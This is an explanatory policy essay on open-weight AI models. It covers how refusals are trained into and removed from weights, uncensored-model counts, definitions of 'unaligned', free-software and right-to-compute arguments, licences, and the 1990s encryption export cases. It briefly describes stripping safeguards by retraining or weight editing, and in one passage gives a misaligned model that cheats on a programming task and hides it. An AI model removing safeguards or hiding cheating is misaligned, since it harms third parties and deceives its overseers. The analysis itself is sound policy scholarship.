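# Open-weight AI models and whether the law can restrict unaligned ones

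## What is an open-weight model, and when is it called unaligned?

An open-weight model is a neural network whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most of the debate about these models concerns large language models, which power chatbots and software agents, but developers also publish the weights of image, speech and video models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral publish the weights of leading models. Anthropic and others sell access to closed models, whose weights stay on company servers. In 2026 officials in Washington and Beijing considered controls on open release. The possible scope of such controls depends on what a release includes and which of several meanings of "unaligned" is intended.

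### Weights and what it takes to run them

A language model works by arithmetic. Software cuts the input text into short pieces called tokens, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. They start as random values, and training adjusts them gradually, over trillions of tokens of text, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a person who opens a file of them sees only a very long table of numbers.

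The parameter file does nothing on its own. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, says a model consists of the parameters, the architecture (the plan of the layers, which fixes where each number goes) and the inference code that carries out the calculation. Publishers normally supply all three.

Hardware also limits where a model can run. Mistral Large 4, which Stanciuc (2026) covered in October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, would need about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, far more than any home computer has. Other models fit on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, and models with more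 than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on figures from the hosting company Hugging Face.

### What a publisher gives up

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro first as a hosted service and then as an open-weight model. When Willison (2026) tried it on 23 October for *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it was available only through Moonshot's application programming interface (API), which customers paid to send text to and get text back from. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Before then, it could have logged every request, cut off a customer, filtered the model's inputs and outputs, or replaced the model with a corrected version. Now anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without Moonshot knowing.

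Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, because people can copy and share the files indefinitely. The publisher also loses track of the copies. When Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the spread of Chinese open models in *Beyond DeepSeek*, they had to rely on download counts, derivative uploads and usage figures from a few cloud services, because no central source has complete data. A publisher can post a safer version but can't force anyone to switch, and people who prefer the old one will keep it.

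The publisher's only remaining control is the licence, which it can enforce only against someone it can identify and sue. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes. Many publishers no longer try to restrict use that much. Meinhardt and colleagues describe Chinese developers moving to standard permissive licences, which allow nearly any use, modification and redistribution.

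Companies have their own reasons for publishing weights. When Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines instead.

### Open weights and open source

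Companies often call such a release "open source", which usually overstates how open it is. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, on the grounds that training data, unlike a program's source code, is not necessarily what people work from when they modify a trained model.

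Most publishers don't meet even that weaker demand. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and a project called Marin as exceptions. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, since Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data.

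The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) uses the words differently, calling a model "fully open" if its licence is approved by the Open Source Initiative, whatever the publisher says about data. DeepSeek's R1, released under the permissive MIT licence, is fully open by this definition, though Lambert classes DeepSeek as open weights only. A legislator who writes an exemption for "open source AI" therefore has to say which meaning applies, because RedMonk's would cover R1 while the Initiative's would cover very few well-known models. The distinction matters less for a law about misuse, because a person needs little besides the weights to change how a model behaves.

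### How a model learns to refuse

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer has the network predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind. The developer then fine-tunes the base model on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. *Uncensored Models*, a blog post by Hartford, a developer who makes models without refusals, explains that a model learns from such examples how to refuse, under what circumstances, and in what words. Developers commonly add a round of reinforcement learning, in which people or other models score the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

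The refusals therefore depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities, and further training can change those weights again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes open-weight safeguards as "relatively easy to remove". Some developers filter dangerous material out of the pre-training text. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considers this approach more robust, but rates the whole field of protections for open models as immature.

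Closed services can also run separate programs that read each request and answer and block some of them, and they can close accounts. These safeguards are on the company's servers, so when a developer publishes a model's weights, only the safeguards built into the weights are included.

### Base, uncensored and misaligned models

A base model has had no safety training, but it may still refuse some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that base models pick up some capacity to refuse during pre-training, presumably because internet text contains many examples of people, and now chatbots, refusing requests.

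An uncensored model is one whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, by further training or by editing the weights. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models that at least 1,055 producers had uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies of these models that run on ordinary hardware. The most common sizes were three to eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

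A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It could refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still cheat on a programming task and hide it. People worry about uncensored models, by contrast, because they may do exactly what their users tell them to.

"Alignment" has more than one meaning in this debate. Hartford uses it for the refusals and political leanings that a chat model absorbs from its training examples, and regards an "unaligned" model as a neutral base on which people can build whatever alignment they like. According to its published description, *WizardLM 30B Uncensored* likewise has no guardrails, so that others can add alignment "of any sort" separately. Safety researchers mostly use "alignment" for the match between a system's aims and its developer's intentions. A warning about "unaligned open models" may therefore refer to a criminal using a compliant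 model or to a system that nobody controls, and evidence for one danger is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. The Singapore Consensus treats the two dangers separately, with a research agenda for each. In disputes over open weights, "unaligned" mostly describes a model without working safeguards, which includes base models and uncensored models but leaves misalignment as a separate problem.

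Of these, misalignment looks the hardest to define in a statute. The Singapore Consensus still lists "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" for behaviour that undermines human control as a research priority, and a court would struggle to apply red lines that researchers have not yet defined.

A legislator could define a lack of safeguards by what the developer did or by how the model behaves, and the two definitions can give different results. In *Model is not uncensored*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user complained that a supposedly uncensored model still warned against making illegal drugs. The developer replied that "uncensored" meant only that the instruction examples contained no refusals, and that the underlying base model had its own biases. The model was therefore uncensored by the first definition but only partly so by the second.

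A behavioural test also needs a list of requests and a pass mark. According to 10a Labs, the commercial service Venice.ai reports a refusal rate of 2.2% for a model it commissioned. Few people would object to calling that model unaligned, but there would be disagreement about models that refuse half the requests. Such a test would also fail some models whose makers meant no harm. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning fine-tuning accidentally weakened safeguards.

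The most workable definition of an unaligned model is one whose safety guardrails have been deliberately removed. 10a Labs defines uncensoring as techniques that "intentionally strip the safety guardrails" from a model, which covers both an act and a state of mind, as legislators normally do when they define an offence. But the definition leaves a large gap because it excludes people who publish base models, since they strip nothing. It is also hard to apply at scale. The company's searches found 17,727 candidate repositories, but its automated classifier rejected 5,367 of them, about three in ten, as false positives that a regulator relying only on names and keywords would have included.

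### Who publishes and hosts the strongest models

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates is about three months behind the best closed model. The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on 1 December. Most of the other main publishers are Chinese. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence, on 4 September according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. DeepSeek released the final version of V4 Pro on 13 August, the same day Alibaba released the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 (吕, 2026, *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Alibaba had never before released the weights of a flagship of that class. A few days earlier, Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for local use, and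 promised the weights of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. DeepSeek later released V4.1 Flash, whose October version tops the list in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

Developers typically publish their models on Hugging Face, an American company. It hosts more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's autumn report. Ollama, a registry and program for running models locally, matters more for some uses. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built around uncensored models; 43% mention Ollama in their documentation, and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

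### Six acts a law might restrict

A law about open-weight models has to restrict something that people do with them. There are six candidates.

1. Training, which produces the weights. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers, as Mozilla recounts.
2. Publishing, which makes the weights available to everyone. Mistral did this in October 2026 when it released Large 4.
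3. Hosting, which means storing the files and sending them to whoever asks. Hugging Face hosts Large 4.
4. Modifying, which changes the weights. Hartford retrained a model called WizardLM on a version of its instruction data without the refusals.
5. Possessing, which means keeping a copy. One account posted 936 compressed uncensored models on Hugging Face and later vanished from the site together with its models. Anyone who had downloaded one could still have it.
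6. Running, which means using the weights to produce answers. Venice.ai sells access to an uncensored model at $0.20 per million input tokens.

People in the industry also use "hosting" to mean running a model for customers. In this list, that counts as running. A law could well treat it differently from storing files, because a company that answers requests could in principle check them, while a site that only distributes files never sees what people ask the model.

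Modifying is the broadest of the six. According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face holds more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, across all model families and including copies. The counts come from different months and used different methods, but the size of the gap suggests that most modification has nothing to do with safeguards, and that a rule against all modification would mainly affect people adapting a model to a language, a trade or a particular chip.

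The acts also involve very different numbers of people. Only well-funded organisations can train a model near the frontier, and a handful of sites do most of the hosting. At least thousands of people modify models. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people possess a model or run one on their own machine.

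## Why do free software advocates claim a right to run any model?

The idea that people may run software for any purpose is about four decades older than the dispute over open weights. It comes from the free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman started in 1984 with a free operating system called GNU. His Free Software Foundation campaigns for the movement. The movement's original demand was about the terms for distributing software. Some AI developers now apply that demand to how models behave, and some American legislators want a similar principle to limit what governments can restrict.

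### Freedom 0

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines a program as free if everyone who obtains a copy has four freedoms. Freedom 0 is to run the program as they wish, for any purpose. Freedom 1 is to study and change it, freedom 2 is to pass on copies, and freedom 3 is to pass on modified versions. A program is nonfree if its distributor denies some users any of these freedoms or charges for them.

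According to the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, someone who writes a program and keeps it private does no wrong to others. The four freedoms therefore give nobody a claim to Anthropic's unpublished weights. They also do not override the law. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman accepts that a person who commits fraud with free software is still guilty of fraud. Freedom 0 is a rule about licences and does not by itself determine what a legislature should permit.

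Stallman opposes licence clauses that forbid any use of a program, even torture. A developer can enforce a licence only through the courts, and a state that tortures people can ignore the clause or have the lawsuit dismissed on national security grounds. A clause against fraud would add nothing where fraud is already a crime. That leaves legal activities that developers disagree about, such as animal experiments or military work. If each developer put their own prohibitions in their licence, anyone building a system from hundreds of components would have to check them all, and Stallman expects that most users would give up and buy proprietary software. There is also a moral objection, that a company selling pens should not have the power to forbid its customers to write certain things.

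The practical argument is weaker for a chatbot than for an operating system, because a chatbot's user typically depends on one model with one licence. It is somewhat stronger when developers merge and retrain each other's models, because the licence restrictions accumulate. The comparison with pens holds only if a model, like a pen, adds little to what a malicious user could do without it, which has to be settled by evidence.

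Stallman also concedes that developers may choose which functions to build and have no obligation to add features for uses they dislike. Training a model to refuse is a choice of this kind, so a model with safeguards can still be free software. But its developer can't forbid users to remove the safeguards, because freedom 1 allows them to change the model and freedom 3 allows them to publish the result.

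### What a model must include

In October 2024 the Free Software Foundation announced that it was developing criteria for machine learning. It said it could not call an application free unless the training data and the scripts for processing it also gave users the four freedoms. If a developer had good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as patients' medical records, the Foundation would still call the application nonfree, though it might excuse people for using it in work vital to society.

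The Open Source Initiative released its Open Source AI Definition the same month. It derived the definition's freedoms from the Foundation's and kept freedom 0 intact, so people may use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". They may also modify it for any purpose, "including to change its output", which would cover removing refusals.

The two organisations disagree about training data. All Things Open, a site about open source, gives a legal reason why the Initiative does not require the full dataset. European copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them, and a stricter rule would exclude every model trained on private medical data. Such a model could qualify as open source AI under the Initiative's definition while the Foundation called it nonfree. A clarification by the Open Source Initiative narrows this gap by listing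 "all legally shareable data" among the required components, so a developer can withhold only data it has no legal right to share. The definition itself was still at version 1.0 in July 2026.

Well-known models fail this standard for different reasons. Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network that promotes open source in organisations, list Llama, Mixtral and Granite as non-compliant. Mistral published Mixtral under the permissive Apache licence, which satisfies freedom 0, but withheld the training data. Meta also restricts how people use Llama. For someone who only wants to run a model without refusals, the restriction on use is the important difference.

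### Hartford's case for uncensored models

In the 2023 post "Uncensored Models", Hartford applies the idea behind freedom 0 to a model's answers as well as its licence. Hartford accepts that popular public chatbots should resist answering dangerous questions, and argues only about models that people obtain and run themselves.

Hartford's bluntest argument is that a model on its owner's computer should answer the owner's questions, just as a toaster, a car or a knife does what its owner wants. Cognitive Computations, a group that Hartford founded, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values. The ownership argument is persuasive when only the owner is affected. If a model refuses to write a crude joke, for example, the owner loses something and nobody gains. But cars can injure other people, so their owners need licences and insurance. Ownership is a good reason to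 let people possess, run and privately modify a model, but a much weaker reason to let them publish the modified weights.

Another argument is that people hold different values. Developers trained many open models in 2023 on ChatGPT's answers, and Hartford thought these models had absorbed American popular culture, deference to American law and a liberal bias. Hartford thinks Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve their own model. This is a good objection to letting one company's preferences spread through everyone's software, particularly on subjects where cultures differ, such as sex, drugs and blasphemy. But it supports having many different sets of safeguards more than it supports having none. Hartford agrees that spreading bomb-making instructions is not a worthy goal, and few of these groups would want their model to do it. Removing bias also takes judgement, and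 one reader asked in the comments how Hartford could recognise a biased answer without introducing a new bias.

Hartford also points to legitimate requests that safeguards block. Novelists need villains who do terrible things, erotic role-play is legal, and wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one. Developers could block fewer of these requests by making refusals more precise, so that a model writes the murder scene but leaves out a working recipe for the poison. More precise refusals would not help the curious person, though, because a would-be attacker can type exactly the same question. Hartford would have the model answer both and leave the attacker to the police. An opponent would have it refuse both, arguing that the curious person loses little. Which policy is better depends on how many attackers there are and how much the answer helps them.

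The last argument is Hartford's technical claim that "composable" alignment, which means building different values onto a neutral base, is impossible without an unaligned model that already follows instructions. This is overstated, because Hartford's own uncensored WizardLM started from the base version of Meta's LLaMA, and any community with a base model could train it on instructions and refusals of its own choosing. An uncensored model saves them work, but people who download it can also use it without adding any values.

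These arguments mostly leave out harm to third parties. Hartford answers that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are for what they do with a knife. Holding users responsible works when the police can find the culprit and a court can remedy some of the harm. It does much less for a pensioner who loses savings to an anonymous fraudster abroad, or for the victims of an attack that kills many people.

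*Freedom or Power?*, by the free software advocates Kuhn and Stallman, defines freedom as the ability to make decisions that mainly affect oneself, and power as the ability to make decisions that affect others more. Kuhn and Stallman were criticising companies that impose restrictive licences, but the distinction applies equally to users. Someone who writes erotica with a model on their own machine is exercising freedom, while someone who uses the same model to defraud a stranger is exercising power. Advocates can fairly reply that fraud is already illegal, and that banning the model would take away the writer's freedom in order to stop the fraudster. This reply is stronger when the model adds little to what the fraudster could do anyway.

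### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some developers have tried to forbid misuse of the weights they publish. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) allow people to use, change and share a model but prohibit certain uses. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one in 2022, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted another soon afterwards. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibits uses including exploiting minors, spreading falsehoods to harm people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the next user. Meta's Llama licence includes an acceptable use policy and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

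Terms like these are incompatible with freedom 0, and the ban on medical advice shows why Stallman objects to them. A clinic with too few doctors might use a model to explain test results, helping its patients and breaking no law, and still violate the licence. The best defence of such clauses is that a developer can prohibit a new kind of abuse on the day it releases a model, years before a legislature does.

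It is less certain that the prohibition binds anyone. A software licence is enforceable mainly because copying a copyrighted work without permission is illegal, which lets the owner attach conditions to that permission. If nobody holds copyright in the weights, people don't need permission to copy them.

In the United States, the argument against copyright in weights looks stronger than the argument for it. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that copyright protects originality, not effort, so the cost of training a model does not make its weights copyrightable. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author, and an automatic process sets the value of each weight. Developers can reply that people chose the training data, architecture and settings, and that copyright can protect a creative selection. But those choices affect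 the weights only through a calculation whose result nobody can foresee, and copyright does not cover methods of calculation. The European Union has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but the EU's Court of Justice limited it in 2004 to investment in gathering existing data, not creating new data, so it is hard to apply to weights.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* leaves open whether anyone can legally control a model's parameters after publishing them. A footnote in the release candidate took no position, and the final version says that weights may be "free by their nature" or may need a licence, and leaves the matter to the courts. InfoQ (2024) reported that the definition requires no particular licensing mechanism because the copyright questions are still evolving. Meta has acted as though it owns its weights. In March 2023 it sent GitHub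 a copyright notice demanding the removal of a tool that downloaded leaked copies of LLaMA.

Without copyright, a developer still has contract law. A person who clicks "I accept" before downloading Llama has probably made a contract with Meta. Someone who gets the same file from a friend or a mirror site may have agreed to nothing, and a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The RAIL requirement to pass the restrictions on has the same weakness, because if one person ignores it, everyone who copies the model from that person may never agree to the restrictions.

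Even if a copyright is valid, a use that the license forbids might not infringe it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that players of the game World of Warcraft who used bots against the rules had broken their contract but had not infringed copyright. The ban on bots did not concern copying or any other right of a copyright owner. A court could well reach the same conclusion about someone who runs a lawfully downloaded model to write fraudulent emails. Stallman had suspected as much, and warned that conditions on use stretch copyright law dangerously.

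In practice, use restrictions work best against organisations that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. An anonymous hobbyist who removes a model's refusals has little to fear from a breach of contract claim.

### Right-to-compute laws

A government can restrict models without owning any copyright or getting anyone's agreement. Supporters of a "right to compute" want to limit that power. Pluribus News' *Right to Compute Bills Push Back on AI Regulation* traces their movement to earlier campaigns for cryptocurrency and access to cryptography. Keith Ammon, a New Hampshire legislator who proposed a constitutional amendment on the right to compute, likened it to press freedom and the Second Amendment.

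Montana enacted the first such law. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government restriction on people's ability "to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Its definition of computational resources includes software, algorithms and machine learning, so it almost certainly covers model weights.

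NetChoice, a technology trade group that supported a similar bill in New Hampshire, calls this test strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard that American courts apply to laws burdening constitutional rights. A Montana city that banned uncensored models would have to prove that the ban served an interest "of the highest order" and that no less restrictive measure would work. The Act's examples of such interests include stopping fraud and protecting people from anyone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes. A rule against distributing such deepfakes would therefore have a good chance of surviving in court, but a ban on possessing every model that can produce them would be much harder to defend.

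For open-weight models the Act has several gaps.

- It protects owning and using, which covers possessing and running a model and probably modifying one. It does not expressly protect publishing or hosting weights.
- It protects only lawful purposes, and the legislature decides what is lawful.
- It is an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can amend or override. The Act does declare that the right is part of the property and free expression guarantees in Montana's constitution, but the courts have the final word on what the constitution means.
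- It leaves federal law untouched, including any future federal restriction on open weights.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, turned the Montana text into a template. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* dates the template to August 2025, and the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes it as essentially identical to Montana's law. The template has had little success so far. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records that the state's House passed a version in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, and it did not become law. A proposed amendment to the state's constitution, which could have bound the legislature, also failed.

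Ohio's bill lists more activities than Montana's law. It would protect the "use, development, deployment, or possession" of computational resources, so it would cover training a model, but like Montana's law it omits publication. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the bill as introduced restrained only state agencies and local governments and left the legislature free to pass any restrictions. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not voted on it by August.

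Montana appears to be the only state with a right-to-compute law as of late 2026. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that Idaho's bill failed in committee. An Arizona bill was still moving in late April 2026, according to LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), and the Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute Moves Forward in Other States* (2026) lists South Carolina among the states considering one.

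Critics cited by Gizmodo expect large companies that want to build data centres without local interference to benefit most. The limits on Ohio's bill give this view some support, since cities and counties regulate land use far more often than software. State legislatures have kept regulating AI themselves. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws between January and the start of July.

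## What did the legal fight over encryption settle?

The right-to-compute movement grew partly out of an earlier campaign for access to encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, programmers sued, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Opponents of controls on open weights cite this history as a legal precedent and as a warning that controls on software don't work. But the courts settled much less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests, and the warning only partly applies to weights.

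### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 the State Department licensed exports of encryption under the same rules as tanks and radar systems. US intelligence agencies depended on intercepting foreign communications, and officials feared that encryption would prevent this. In 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which regulated it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to go abroad. The department counted posting an encryption program on a website as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out, so for most programmers the rule restricted publishing. It never stopped Americans from possessing or running strong encryption within the United States.

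Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had broken the export rules, as Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back* recounts. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charges, so no court decided whether releasing PGP was a crime.

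The rules treated printed code differently from electronic code. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of a newer version and turned them back into a working program. The Commerce Department kept printed code outside its rules but reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

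The government also tried to influence the encryption Americans used at home. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two agencies each held half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the wiretap and keep the encryption by forging the data that identified a chip to investigators. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

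### Three lawsuits

Phil Karn, an engineer, set out to challenge the distinction between code on paper and code on disk. In early 1994 he asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with pages of encryption source code, needed an export licence. The department said it didn't. He then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article".

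In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with the government. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the munitions list, which left only Karn's constitutional claims. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the disk's source code and comments, but found that the government was regulating what the disk could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. He therefore upheld the rule under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important interest without restricting more speech than necessary. Karn had objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, but the judge refused to weigh that objection, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. A government defending controls on weights could cite the same reasoning against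 the argument that similar models are available abroad.

An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after the rules moved to the Commerce Department, and new rules in January 2000 lifted the restrictions on the code on the disk. Karn then let the court dismiss the case as moot, writing in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted" (Karn, 2000).

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, got further in court. He had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled less than four printed pages. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint. Snuffle was partly a political joke about this gap, because it showed how to build an encryption program around any good hash function. The State Department said he needed a licence to export the source code and the academic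 paper about it, but later dropped its claim over the paper.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes publication depend on official permission. It also lacked the limits that could have made it lawful. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and no court could review the result.

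The majority called its holding narrow. It said much software is surely not expressive, and it took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. It noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately imperil national security, a danger that can justify a prior restraint in rare cases. The dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine and considered exporting it closer to conduct than to speech.

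Less than five months later, the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. After the government relaxed its rules, Bernstein's lawyers asked the court to send the case back, according to the document archive of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003), a digital rights group that supported the suit. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 the district court ruled for the government because he lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. This history comes from Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, which records no settlement. Rozenshtein (2024) says in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department settled with Bernstein, but Peter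 Junger was the plaintiff who settled.

Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department said its controls covered four of the five programs he submitted. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but an electronic copy would have needed a licence. A district court ruled against Junger, holding that encryption source code was too functional to count as protected speech.

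The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But the judges said that what the code does also matters in deciding how far the government may regulate it. They pointed to intermediate scrutiny and accepted that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harms are real and that the rule would reduce them. They did not decide whether the encryption rules passed this test, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the relaxed version of the rules. Junger settled instead, explaining in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that continuing would have risked his victory on appeal.

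### What "code is speech" leaves out

Of the three cases, only Junger's left an appeals court ruling in force on whether source code is speech. That ruling binds federal courts in four states, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The only court to rule on the merits of Karn's case decided against him. Bernstein's victory has no legal force, though other judges have cited its reasoning. None of the cases established that people may publish whatever code they like.

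Rozenshtein's more accurate summary is that something can be speech even though it is code. A court must still ask whether a particular rule targets what the code expresses or what it does. Under *Junger*, code qualifies as speech easily, perhaps too easily. Rozenshtein quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection that a padlock is also the best way to explain how that padlock works, so the Sixth Circuit's reasoning could turn almost any object into speech.

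Even a clear win on the first step would leave plenty of room for regulation. Fraud and perjury consist of words, and both are crimes. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a LessWrong post on the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, likewise answers people who have revived the slogan by pointing out that governments regulate many things that are technically speech.

### Why the government relaxed its rules

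The government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. At first, companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits, which a well-equipped attacker could break by trying every possible key. From the end of 1996 they could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover keys, and in 1998 the government dropped that condition. In September 1999 it announced that companies would be able to sell retail products of any strength to most of the world after a one-time review. The rules of January 2000 put this into effect and also let people post publicly available source code if they notified the government.

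Court losses explain only part of this. A 2002 government brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, points out that the President announced the 1996 move to the Commerce Department three weeks before the court struck down the old rules in Bernstein's case. The new rules also kept largely the same licensing policy. By September 1999 the government had lost one appeal, and that loss was not final. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999), a legal analysis published the week after the appeal ruling, said the ruling would force a rethink if it survived, which it called "a huge 'if'".

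The lawsuits probably explain why public source code received special treatment. This treatment gave the three plaintiffs most of what they wanted and let the government avoid a final ruling on the licensing system.

Commercial interests better explain the other changes. The largest, which relaxed export controls on retail products, did little for academics who wanted to publish code. It helped American software companies a great deal, because they had been selling weakened products abroad while their foreign competitors did not have to weaken theirs. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

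The futility of the export controls strengthened the companies' case. Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, remembers receiving a CD of the OpenBSD operating system in Sri Lanka around 2001, with a T-shirt printed with the source code of an encryption program written in Germany. American rules did not cover that code. But Karn had told officials in the mid-1990s that the same programs were available abroad, and the controls lasted for years afterwards. Foreign availability seems to have become decisive only when American companies were losing sales because of it.

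The controls also had some effect while they lasted. Anyone determined to get strong encryption could, but many ordinary users abroad had browsers with weak 40-bit keys because that was what American companies were allowed to export. Controls on models could similarly affect what most people use without stopping a determined minority.

### Does the comparison hold for weights?

Strong encryption mostly keeps information secret or verifies where it came from. It can help a terrorist hide a plan but not devise one. A language model can write software, search for security flaws and answer questions about chemistry, so its possible harms are more varied and more direct. Its legitimate uses are more varied too. A restriction on weights might therefore prevent more harm than the encryption rules did, but also block more legitimate uses.

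Encryption software is far easier to recreate from scratch than a frontier model. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, and anyone could retype Snuffle in an afternoon. Reproducing a frontier model from a description requires a large computing cluster. Printing the weights isn't a practical way to avoid the rules either. At two characters per parameter and 3,000 characters per page, Mistral Large 4's trillion parameters would fill more than 600 million pages. A T-shirt could hold only a negligible fraction of a large model, although Muffett predicted in a blog reply to Rozenshtein that people would be printing model weights on T-shirts by 2026.

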